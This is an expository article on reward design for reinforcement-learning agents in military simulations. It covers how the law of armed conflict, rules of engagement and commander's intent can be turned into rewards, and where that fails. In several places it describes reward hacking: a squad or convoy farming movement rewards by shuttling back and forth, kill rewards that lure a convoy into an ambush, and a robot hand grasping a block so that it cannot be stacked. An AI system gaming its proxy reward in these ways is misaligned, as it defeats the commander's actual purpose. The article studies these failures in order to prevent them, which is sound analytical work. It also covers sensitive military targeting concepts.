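# Reward design for reinforcement-learning agents bound by rules of engagement and commander's intent

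## What the agent must obey and how a reward steers it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the reward function, which gives the agent a number after each step, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the expected total. The method has produced programs that play Go and several video games better than people. Military researchers now use it in combat simulations and in software for testing plans.

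An officer in the situations these simulations depict works under the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and the commander's stated purpose for the mission. These are expressed in words, and they shape a reinforcement-learning agent only if someone translates them into a form it can compute with. Reward design is largely this work of translation, which usually produces numbers or fixed limits on what the agent may do.

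### Law, rules, orders and doctrine

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs the conduct of war. States make it through treaties and settled practice, and it binds individuals as well as governments. Distinction, its most basic principle, requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives and to spare civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The main treaty text for these principles is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though its armed forces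 accept the principles as law.

Rules of engagement tell a force when, where and how it may use its weapons. They may be stricter than the law but not looser. A government may cap incidental civilian harm below the level that the law would tolerate. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists rules that any country can adapt, in numbered series on subjects such as warning shots, target identification, border crossings and land mines. National authorities issue the rules, which some countries treat as guidance and others as lawful commands. In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officer, issues standing rules for all forces. The version of 13 June 2005 was still current when the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, appeared. Soldiers in the field often see only a summary on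 a pocket card.

Almost everyone who reviewed the Sanremo drafts believed that real rules of engagement must stay classified. Researchers who build unclassified simulations therefore depend on generic rules, such as the Sanremo menu or the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, a guide from the US Naval War College's law journal for war games as well as operations.

An operations order assigns the mission and gives tactical instructions. Rules of engagement do not assign missions, and Cole and colleagues add that they give no tactical instructions either. The order normally includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the mission's purpose and desired end state, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. In an invented example, a convoy must bring food and medicine to a town cut off by fighting. The order specifies a road and an arrival time. The rules of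 engagement allow the escort to fire only at people who are attacking it or about to. The intent is that the townspeople get their supplies and that the convoy starts no new fighting. If the bridge on the specified road is down, a lieutenant who knows the intent will look for another road, and will not shoot a way through a roadblock to save an hour.

Doctrine is a military's published advice on how to conduct operations. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs develops it for the US forces acting together, and each service also writes its own. In the Air Force, the LeMay Center does this on behalf of the chief of staff, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* has since 2019 described joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgment paramount in all situations. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary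 of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) distinguishes doctrine from policy, which directs and assigns tasks, and does not allow doctrinal terms to conflict with law, regulation or policy. The dictionary also often relies on the ordinary English meaning of verbs common in military orders, such as "protect", "delay" and "neutralize". Staff officers can work with those meanings, but a programmer who has to compute whether a squad has neutralized something needs a more exact definition.

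When these instruments conflict, the law takes precedence. Rules of engagement must stay within the law, the order and the commander's intent must stay within the rules, and the commander's judgment overrides doctrine. A commander who finds the rules too restrictive cannot loosen them through a statement of intent and must ask higher authority to change them. The Sanremo Handbook includes a message format for such requests.

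Self-defence complicates this ranking. Cole and colleagues treat it as available in every situation, including armed conflict, but national laws define it differently, and in some countries the rules of engagement do not govern it at all. If the convoy's escort came from two countries, one contingent might be justified in firing at an approaching car when the other was not. The designer therefore has to decide which country's rules apply to the agent before setting any reward values.

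### From score to behaviour

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, sets out the standard formalism while describing a prototype planning tool from the US Military Academy at West Point. At each time step the agent observes the state, a description of the situation such as the positions of friendly and enemy troops. It picks an action, perhaps a step in some direction or a shot. The simulator works out the next state, and the reward function returns a number. The policy is the learned rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward from the present step onward with later rewards discounted:

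$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The agent plays the scenario repeatedly, at first more or less at random, and the training algorithm makes an action more probable when the return that follows it is better than expected.

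The discount factor $\gamma$ can change which road the convoy takes. Suppose that arrival earns 10 points. The short road takes 50 steps, but after 40 of them the trucks must force their way through a crowded market, which the designer penalises by 1 point. The bypass takes 100 steps and disturbs nobody. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the short road is worth $10 \times 0.99^{50} - 0.99^{40} \approx 5.4$ points and the bypass $10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$, so training steers the convoy through the market. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are about 8.6 and 9.0, so training steers it onto the bypass. The reward for arrival and the penalty for the market are the same in both cases, so a lawyer who reviewed only the list of rewards would miss the setting that changed the route.

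Corbett's own list shows what a complete reward function looks like. The task is an "attack to destroy", in which one squad of about ten soldiers must put another out of action:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy unit killed (episode ends in success) | +5 |
| Friendly squad killed (episode ends in failure) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
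| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time limit of 5,000 steps reached | 0 |

If we ignore discounting and the small movement terms and assume that the entries add up, a squad that kills all ten enemies without loss scores 9.5, one that kills all ten but loses nine of its own scores 5.0, and one that never makes contact scores 0. Training on these numbers therefore strongly favours a victory with one survivor over a day without a fight. A commander would agree with that ranking for some missions but not for most patrols, and the table is the same for both.

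The values also make the written reward, or proxy reward, diverge from the tactical aim in a smaller way. Corbett describes a deduction at each time step to hurry the squad along, but the published table has no penalty for time itself, and a move forward earns more points than a move back loses. If every time step is a decision, a squad that moved back and forth for a whole episode would collect about 3 points. This estimate comes from the published values, not from a training run. Such behavior would be a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

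This problem comes from the training algorithm, not from carelessness in one prototype. The algorithm works on states, actions and rewards, and the reason for the mission is none of these, so two missions with opposite purposes but identical reward values produce the same policy. Suppose a squad has to destroy the enemy so that a relief convoy can pass, and the enemy leaves. A sergeant would stop because the road is open. The agent hasn't yet received the +5 for destroying the enemy, so under this reward table it can increase its return by giving chase.

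The agent's observations matter as much as its reward. Corbett's agents receive only the coordinates of their own position and of the objective, so the policy cannot tell a street full of civilians from the same street when it is empty. With a heavy penalty for civilian deaths, the agent could at best learn to avoid that street altogether. It could not learn to hold fire when civilians are there, as the principle of distinction requires.

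When an agent is trained with reinforcement learning, the reward determines which responses it learns, even if the agent receives the order itself as text or as extra inputs. Including the order widens what the agent can respond to, and some newer planning systems use language models that can process the text.

### Opponents, wargames, plans and dogfights

Most of the published work takes place in simulation. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (Black and Darken, 2024) quotes US joint planning doctrine, which defines a wargame as a representation of conflict in a synthetic environment in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Black and Darken, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, want learning agents in wargames partly as opponents. They write that planners mostly assess their own side's plan and give little thought to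 how an adversary with different goals would react, and that an agent that has learned its own tactics may do things no planner thought to list. They also hope to turn the agents into decision aids for commanders. Chinese developers have done similar work. Black and Darken describe AlphaWar, a wargaming system inspired by DeepMind's StarCraft II player, and Mozi, a joint-operations simulation on which Chinese researchers also train agents.

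They are enthusiastic, but they sensibly caution that military scenarios can begin and branch in far more ways than board and video games, which have fixed rules and known variables, and that winning does not show that planners can learn anything from an agent. An opponent agent that ignores the rules of engagement may be a fair model of an enemy who does the same, but its reward function cannot be reused unchanged for the friendly side.

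Corbett intends the prototype for testing plans. It takes a leader's plan from the Army's existing map software and replays it in a simulator, and it is meant eventually to propose better courses of action within six hours, on a computer that costs \$4,000 to \$5,000. The work is at an early stage. The scenario pits two squads with small arms against each other in a mock village at Fort Irwin, California, without vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and the simulator cannot represent a squad that sends two soldiers ahead to look. In the first experiments, a simulated squad followed the route its leader had drawn, which tested whether the software worked more than whether the tactics were good.

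The best-known demonstration comes from air combat. In August 2020, a reinforcement-learning agent won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Learning agents have since flown a modified F-16 in real airspace with safety pilots on board, though the aircraft is still experimental.

The term "military AI" blurs the difference between fielded systems and experimental agents trained by reward. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform built around a digital map display, was in use in every US combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Its wide use is not evidence that a reward-trained agent makes recommendations inside it. The legal category of autonomous weapons also does not depend on whether a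 system uses reinforcement learning. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes as typical the US definition, which covers weapon systems that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The paper notes that anti-radiation missiles and even landmines meet this definition, although landmines do not learn. An agent that fights only in a simulator does not meet it, but the same policy would count if somebody installed it in a weapon and let it choose targets.

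### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Targeting is the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. The joint definition, which a U.S. Air Force publication on unit-level targeting repeats, includes the rules of engagement among the things to consider. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The text is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

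The Pentagon replied that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both positions can be true, since the chapter concerns the future and the statement concerns the present. Doctrine is also advisory and does not authorise any weapon. Still, the shift the chapter outlines, from humans initiating actions to software initiating them while humans monitor, would change how a flawed reward can cause harm. An agent's bad choice would go ahead unless the monitor noticed in time, rather than waiting as a recommendation for someone to act on.

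The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tool they use. Existing US policy, which also governs the review of such weapons before they enter service, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, Britain calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for appropriate levels of judgment and care. None of these phrases gives a designer a numerical value to use.

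Later developments have been mostly organisational. The U.S. Air Force's targeting doctrine of 1 May 2026 incorporated changes from the joint text, but the service's summary lists revised definitions and civilian-harm requirements and does not mention AI. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

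On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners want to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The Army has meanwhile ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If any of those programmes uses reinforcement learning, reward functions that now govern only simulated squads will affect how real weapons are used.

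## Sorting an order into goals, prohibitions and judgments

Before choosing any numbers, a designer has to take the order apart and decide what kind of instruction each clause contains. The relief convoy from the earlier example now gets a fuller order:

- The convoy must deliver medical supplies to the town's clinic by dusk.
- Armed vehicles may not enter the hospital zone, a marked area that lies across the shortest road to the clinic.
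- The escort may use force only against a hostile act or hostile intent, and must warn first where possible.
- The commander's intent is that the clinic gets its supplies and that the townspeople let the next convoy pass.

### Taking the clauses apart

Most clauses in an order contain one or more of five elements. A goal is something the commander wants to happen, and a prohibition names something that must not happen. A permission lets the agent do something without requiring it. A duty requires an action, often only under certain conditions. A matter of judgment depends on something that no sensor reports directly, so someone has to infer or weigh it.

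*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022), a paper from the US Military Academy on whether autonomous weapons could follow the law, illustrates two of these distinctions with chess. White must make the first move, while a player whose pieces are in the right places may castle. A program that castled at every opportunity would break no rule but would lose many games. Schieman argues that soldiers grasp such differences intuitively, whereas a programmer has to spell them out.

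| Part of the order | Kind | What the simulator has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver supplies to the clinic | Goal | Supplies in the hands of the clinic's staff |
| By dusk | Condition on the goal | Time of day |
| No armed vehicles in the hospital zone | Prohibition | The zone's boundary and which vehicles carry weapons |
| No force except against a hostile act or hostile intent | Prohibition | Use of force and the reason for it |
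| Force against a hostile act or hostile intent | Permission | An attack, or the threat of one |
| Whether someone shows hostile intent | Judgment | Only outward signs, such as speed or a raised weapon |
| Warn first where possible | Conditional duty, with a judgment about "possible" | Earlier warnings and the time left |
| The townspeople let the next convoy pass | Goal that needs judgment | Events after the mission has ended |

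The word "only" in the third clause makes it both a ban on most uses of force and a permission for the rest. "By dusk" is less clear, and the commander would need to specify whether supplies that arrive an hour late are worth nearly as much as punctual ones or nothing at all. A clinic that needs bandages can probably wait, but one that runs its refrigerators on the convoy's fuel may not be able to.

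The designer also has to look for what the order leaves out. Cole and colleagues require every set of rules to cover individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if the rule on a subject is a flat ban. The convoy's order has no rule on protecting others, so it doesn't specify whether the escort may step in if gunmen attack townspeople in front of the trucks. Under the Sanremo Handbook, a commander has no authority to use a measure the rules don't list, except in individual or unit self-defence.

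American rules often work the other way round. Some measures need approval from the President, the Secretary of Defense or a regional commander, but otherwise, according to the *Operational Law Handbook*, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic until somebody restricts it. The two systems agree on the gunmen, because only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise US troops to defend foreign civilians. But if the escort wants to put a barrier across a side street and the order does not mention barriers, an agent built on the Sanremo approach should start without that action available, while one built on the American approach should usually start with it. The choice of default affects every other action the order leaves out in the same way.

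Clauses can also conflict. Suppose a gunman fires on the convoy and runs into the hospital zone, and the designer must decide whether an armed vehicle can follow him. Self-defence, as Cole and colleagues describe it, includes pursuing an attacker who still shows hostile intent, though rules of engagement may limit how far. Schieman counts this need to read rules together among the main obstacles to legal compliance by machines, since a program that checks one clause at a time will find a permission in one place and a prohibition in another. Cole and colleagues tell commanders who find their rules unclear to ask higher authority at once. A designer should do the same rather than settle the conflict by giving one clause a larger weight. The sorting should therefore produce a list of questions for the commander and the legal adviser as well as a table.

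### A permission to fire is not a reason to fire

A permission belongs in the list of actions open to the agent in a given state and should add nothing to the reward. The escort then has a reason to fire only when firing protects something that already has value, such as the trucks or their crews.

A designer can easily missort an order by copying a reward table from another mission. Corbett's squad earned 0.45 points for each enemy soldier killed, which made sense because its order was to destroy the enemy. Suppose a designer gives the convoy 10 points for delivery and 1 point for each attacker hit, because the rules allow the escort to shoot attackers. The convoy earns 10 points on a quiet road. On a second road, with an ambush, the escort expects to hit four attackers and the convoy still delivers nine times out of ten, for an average of $0.9 \times 10 + 4 = 13$ points. Training would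 send the convoy into the ambush, and every shot the escort fired there would comply with the rules of engagement.

For some forces, the clause also contains a duty. The *Operational Law Handbook* gives American unit commanders a "right and obligation" to defend their units, while Cole and colleagues report that other countries recognise only a right. An agent standing in for an American commander therefore needs a penalty for failing to defend the unit, even if nobody dies. American unit commanders may also limit individual soldiers' right to defend themselves. The same sentence can therefore fall under different headings, depending on the country and rank of the person the agent represents.

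The permission also comes in degrees. Cole and colleagues describe a range of options that runs from the presence of troops through warnings, physical force and batons to firearms, and they expect soldiers to choose the least harmful one that will work. The American rules are looser and allow more force than the attack used, up to what a decisive response requires. Neither standard makes much sense for an agent that can only move or shoot, so the designer may have to add actions before the agent can follow either one.

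### Hostile intent is an inference

The US defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent force against American forces or other designated people or property, or the threat of force to impede the mission. "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate. Cole and colleagues look for both the capability and the intention to attack. They list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within its range or ignoring a warning, but caution that no checklist can settle the question. A camera can record all of these signs but not what the person intends to do.

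*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews to examine how American, British, French and German forces applied the idea in Afghanistan. A French commander described a shepherd who talked on his phone as a convoy left its base. The commander thought the shepherd was clearly reporting the convoy's position. He would not have ordered anyone to fire, but he thought many other forces would have. An American commander recalled a soldier who mistook a speeding car for an attack and used deadly force. The car was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. The commander said that the soldier had followed the rules and that the Afghans had done nothing wrong.

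Gaston cites a US Defense Department study that placed such mistaken perceptions of hostile intent among the leading causes of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. But European soldiers, whose right of self-defence usually came from domestic criminal law, told Gaston that a narrow reading of hostile intent left them exposed to indirect threats and made civilians harder to protect. A designer therefore cannot rely on a single definition of hostile intent, because these four allies did not share one.

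Better sensors help only up to a point. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so Ramos authorised fire. It went to the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that a person must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. The episode supports that conclusion less than it first appears to, because a human made the mistaken judgment, and Ramos grants that software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped. It is better evidence that several sources can agree and still be wrong.

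Simulators make the problem look smaller than it is. Whoever writes a scenario decides which drivers are attackers, so the reward function can look up the answer even though the agent cannot. Suppose the designer deducts $L$ points for shooting a harmless driver and $C$ points for letting an attacker through. If $p$ is the probability that a driver is an attacker, given everything the agent can observe, firing costs $(1-p)L$ on average and holding fire costs $pC$. Training therefore favours firing when

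$$p > \frac{L}{L + C}$$

With $L = 50$ and $C = 10$, the agent fires once it is more than 83 percent sure. No rule of engagement contains that threshold; the designer set it, perhaps without realising, by choosing the two penalties.

The agent's estimate of the probability that a car carries an attacker depends on how often attacks occur in its training scenarios. Designers like scenarios in which something happens, so suppose that half of the approaching cars in training carry attackers. If 90 percent of attackers speed and 10 percent of harmless drivers do, a speeding car has a 90 percent chance of carrying an attacker, and the agent learns to fire. In a town where one car in a thousand carries an attacker, that chance is below 1 percent. With the same penalties, the agent still fires at speeding cars, but almost all of them now have harmless drivers.

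The legal test given by Cole and colleagues is whether the soldier reasonably believed an attack was imminent, given the facts known at the time. A reward based on the hidden truth about whether an attack was imminent penalises a reasonable mistake and does not penalise a reckless shot that happens to hit an attacker. To apply the test as written, the designer would have to score each shot on what the agent could observe when it fired.

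### "Warn first" needs a memory

A warning gives people the chance to stop, and Cole and colleagues also value it as a test of intent. A driver who brakes at a shout was probably harmless, while one who keeps coming is more suspicious, though he may not have heard it. The duty to warn applies only when there is time, so an escort under sudden fire may shoot back at once.

The duty to warn is hard to capture in a reward function because it concerns the past. At the moment of firing, the positions, speeds and ammunition in the simulator may be identical whether or not the escort gave a warning. A Markov reward, the standard kind, depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies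 or a ranking of whole histories. For each definition, they proved that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express.

One of their small examples has the same structure as "warn first". A car approaches in two stages. While it is far away, the escort either warns the driver or stays silent, and when it is near, the escort either fires or holds fire. Assume that hostile intent is already clear and there was time to warn, so the order rules out only silence followed by fire. Let $w$ be the reward for a warning and $f$ the reward for firing, with nothing for silence or for holding fire:

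| Behaviour | Allowed? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Warn, then hold fire | Yes | $w$ |
| Warn, then fire | Yes | $w + f$ |
| Stay silent, then hold fire | Yes | $0$ |
| Stay silent, then fire | No | $f$ |

The three permitted behaviours score equally only if $w$ and $f$ are both zero, and then the forbidden one scores the same as the others. The designer can rank the forbidden behaviour last by letting the permitted scores differ, for instance with $w = 1$ and $f = -1$. But then the escort gains a point for shouting at anyone it meets, including people queueing for bread, and loses a point for every lawful shot.

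Even this looser approach fails for some orders. Suppose the convoy must return by a different road from the one it took out, to avoid ambush. The north and south roads have rewards $n_1$ and $s_1$ on the way out and $n_2$ and $s_2$ on the way back. Each permitted trip must beat each forbidden one, so $n_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 + n_2$ must both exceed $n_1 + n_2$ and $s_1 + s_2$. This is impossible because the two permitted trips have the same combined reward as the two forbidden ones. No choice of rewards will work unless the state at the clinic records which road the convoy took out.

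*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) identifies two limits on these results. They assume a fixed description of the state, and one of the original counterexamples depends on a situation that the agent never reaches. Still, the problem also arises outside contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, nearly every setting they tried produced some tasks that no Markov reward could express. They also supply an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete model of a finite environment, so it is more practical for checking a single clause in a small model than for a full combat simulator. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so a reward designed for one town may fail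 when reused in another.

To repair "warn first", the designer adds the missing memory, which can be as simple as a flag that switches on when the escort warns a driver. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) offer a more general method in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine is a small set of states, with transitions between them, that runs alongside the simulator. Certain events move it from one state to another, and each state gives different rewards. In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves to its second state once the robot has the coffee, and the robot earns a point for reaching the office only in that state.

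For the convoy, the machine starts in a state called "not warned", where firing costs 10 points. A warning moves it to "warned", where firing at a driver who still shows hostile intent costs nothing. If the driver stops or turns away, the machine goes back to the start. Formally, if $s$ is the simulator's state and $u$ the machine's, then after action $a$ leads to $s'$ the machine moves to

$$u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s, a, s')\big)$$

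where $L$, the labelling function, reports which events have just occurred and $\delta_u$ is the table of moves. The agent has to observe $u$ as well as $s$. Given both, the reward is Markovian again and ordinary training methods apply.

Warning one car does not warn the next, so each vehicle needs its own reward machine. A single machine for twenty vehicles would need $2^{20}$, or about a million, states. The warning requirement also needs an exception for attacks that leave no time to warn. Reward machines can tell apart only those histories that a finite set of patterns, known as regular expressions, can describe. They can handle "after three warnings", but they cannot keep a count that has no upper limit.

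A more serious limitation for rules of engagement is that a reward machine only tracks events and relies on a labelling function to detect them. Code that detects "the escort gave a warning" is easy to write, but code that detects "this driver shows hostile intent" would have to solve the original problem of judging intent.

### Why the intent does not fit in the machine

Suppose the convoy reaches the clinic before dusk and finds it empty because the staff moved their patients to a school the day before. A reward machine that rewards arrival at the clinic will still give the agent its reward, while a lieutenant who knows the intent will ask where the patients went. The designer could handle this case by adding an event called "clinic has moved" and a new branch to the diagram, but the next surprise might be a washed-out road, or a group of elders who offer to carry the boxes in themselves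 if the soldiers stay outside the town. The designer has to list a reward machine's events in advance, and commanders issue an intent because no such list can cover everything that might happen.

The second half of the intent adds a timing problem, because nobody will know whether the townspeople let the next convoy pass until after the present mission has ended. The outcome also depends on how the townspeople feel about what they saw, which few combat simulators model. The goal is partly about what remains possible, since the road should stay open even if nobody sends another convoy for a month. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) calls goals of this kind modal tasks. It examines them, along with tasks that have several objectives or involve attitudes to risk, as further cases that Markov rewards can fail to express.

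The designer can at least record which clauses the intent can override. The intent can override the deadline or the choice of road if keeping to either would defeat the purpose, but armed vehicles must stay out of the hospital zone however badly the clinic needs the supplies.

### Rules of engagement in machine-readable form

Several groups have tried to write rules of engagement so that software can apply them directly, without turning them into rewards. *Representing multi-national rules of engagement using ontologies and rules as constraints* (Santos, de la Fuente Martin and colleagues, 2015) encodes the Sanremo rules in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that a program can reason about. The software checks possible courses of action against the rules and is meant to support planners. The researchers took up the problem because rules of engagement vary between countries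 and appear in manuals that people have to interpret.

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, describes an unmanned vehicle's mission as a chart of goals with three kinds of exit. The vehicle may succeed, fail for good, or detect that continuing would breach a constraint. The third exit usually leads to a different next step from ordinary failure. In the convoy's case, a blocked road might lead to another road, while a route into the hospital zone might lead to a halt and a radio call. A constraint can also require the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

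Software can use this format to prove that no path through the chart has a vehicle breaking a constraint, and that at least one path completes the mission. Brutzman and colleagues regard this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where correct conduct is harder to prove and the reward for a mission goal may outweigh the reward for ethical behaviour. Their criticism is fair for an agent governed by rewards alone, but a designer can also bar some actions outright.

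The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, which Brutzman and colleagues state openly. Their model records whether a vehicle can recognise an approaching breach, but the conditions that count as a breach are defined outside the model, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. They also assume that the vehicle understands its surroundings well enough and that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between priorities. These assumptions are reasonable for the hospital zone, whose boundary is a line on a map, but they leave most of the difficulty of judging hostile intent outside the proof.

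More recent work gives the rules to a language model in plain English. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), which concerns networks of military sensors and devices, includes ten rules of engagement for a checkpoint, six marked critical and four high priority. The first forbids lethal or violent force unless "hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and the last makes defensive monitoring the default when intent is ambiguous. The default is sensible, but the first rule requires more certainty from sensors than Cole and colleagues expect even from soldiers.

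The wording also shows how easily a clause can change category when someone rewrites it for a machine. One rule requires the system to attempt de-escalation before using any force, even if there is no time, whereas American troops should de-escalate if they can but are not required to. Another rule lets the system only observe and report whenever it suspects that noncombatants are present. Noncombatants are always present in the convoy's town, so an escort that followed this rule literally could not return fire there. A government may choose to be that strict, but it should do so knowingly.

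*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement, mission plans and the commander's intent into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For designated kinds of engagement, force could go ahead only if each named officer's separate legal check returned an "allow", so that one compromised component could not authorise it alone. The proposal leaves its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Its layered approval suits the clauses that call for judgment, because it keeps identifiable people responsible for them. Treating the intent as one more clause is harder to defend, because a clause that reads "deliver to the clinic" would still send the trucks to an empty clinic when the patients are at the school.

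## Turning priorities into weighted reward terms

Sorting the convoy's order leaves the designer with several goals that compete. The supplies should reach the clinic by dusk, and although the order doesn't mention it, the commander also wants the vehicles back. Good positions along the way help with both. The training algorithm needs a single number at each step, so designers usually score each goal separately, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

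$$r_t = w_1 r_t^{\text{mission}} + w_2 r_t^{\text{losses}} + w_3 r_t^{\text{time}} + w_4 r_t^{\text{position}}$$

### Weights are exchange rates

The ratio between two weights sets the rate at which the agent will give up one thing to get another. Only these ratios matter, because training compares totals, and doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the agent earns 100 points if the convoy delivers by dusk and loses 10 for each vehicle lost. Losing ten vehicles therefore cancels out one delivery. Training maximises the average total, so the same rate applies to risks, and the agent will sacrifice a vehicle if doing so raises the chance of delivery by more than ten percentage points.

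Few commanders could say whether a truck is worth 10 points or 15, but most could say how many trucks they would lose to get the clinic supplied, so the designer should ask that and work out the weights from the answer. A fixed penalty per truck may not match what the commander says. Suppose delivery earns 100 points, each lost truck deducts 10, and the last of six trucks can still carry the essential medicines. An agent that loses five trucks and delivers scores 50, while one that stays at base scores 0. If the commander would accept losing one truck but not five, the penalty needs to grow with each loss. With 10 points for the first truck, 20 for the second and so on, the first four losses cancel the delivery reward.

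Researchers rarely state how their published reward functions trade one objective against another, but readers can usually work it out. Toubman's Leiden doctoral thesis on computer-controlled aircraft for pilot training, *Calculated Moves* (2020), describes a dogfighting agent by Leuenberger and Wiering that gained 5 points for each bullet that hit and lost 25 for being shot down. Five hits destroyed an aircraft, so a kill earned as many points as being shot down lost. The agent also earned up to 0.1 points per step for altitude, to keep it off the ground, so 250 steps at maximum height were worth as much as a kill.

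A badly chosen term can also penalise something the commander wants. Yao and colleagues scored air-combat behaviour with weights of 0.7 for the outcome, 0.2 for the share of time spent untracked by radar or missiles, and 0.1 for the share of missiles that hit. Toubman objects that one aircraft in a pair may deliberately expose itself so that the other can shoot. The untracked-time term would lower the team's score for doing so.

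### Discounting changes the rates

The discount factor changes the relative value of events that happen at different times. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a delivery two hours away is worth $100 \times 0.99^{120} \approx 30$ points now, while losing a truck now still subtracts the full 10. A delivery is therefore worth three trucks at departure, five and a half with an hour to go, and ten at the clinic's gate. The agent will protect its trucks carefully at first and become more willing to risk them as it nears the clinic, although nobody specified that change.

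The right discount also depends on the length of the time step. Suppose a programmer lets the agent decide every ten seconds instead of every minute but leaves the discount at 0.99. Two hours now contain 720 steps, and the delivery is worth $100 \times 0.99^{720} \approx 0.07$ points at departure, less than a hundredth of a truck's value. The convoy would probably learn to stay at base. To keep the old rates, the programmer has to change the discount to $0.99^{1/6} \approx 0.998$ per step.

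If lateness matters because the clinic closes at dusk, the designer should write that deadline into the mission term and keep the discount close to 1. With a discount of 0.999 per minute, the delivery is worth 89 points at departure, so its value measured in trucks rises only from about nine at the start to ten at the gate. However, a discount this high makes the return depend on many more events that are distant and partly random, which usually makes learning slower and less stable.

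### Rewarding progress without rewarding detours

An untrained agent that earns nothing until it reaches the clinic may drive around for a very long time before it gets there by accident. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps. For instance, the agent might earn 1 point for each kilometre gained towards the clinic and lose 0.5 for each kilometre lost. A trip one kilometre forward and one kilometre back then earns 0.5 points, and without discounting, 200 such trips are worth as much as a delivery. A convoy with the whole afternoon ahead of it would earn the most by shuttling back and forth until the last moment at which it could still reach the clinic by dusk, and then making the delivery. Corbett's squad had a similar imbalance between its rewards for approach and retreat.

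An intermediate reward can also teach the agent a behavior that keeps it from completing the task. Toubman recounts an experiment by Popov and colleagues, who wanted a robotic hand to stack blocks and rewarded it for grasping one. In one case, the hand learned to grasp the block in a way that made it impossible to stack.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add intermediate rewards without changing what the agent should ultimately do. The designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

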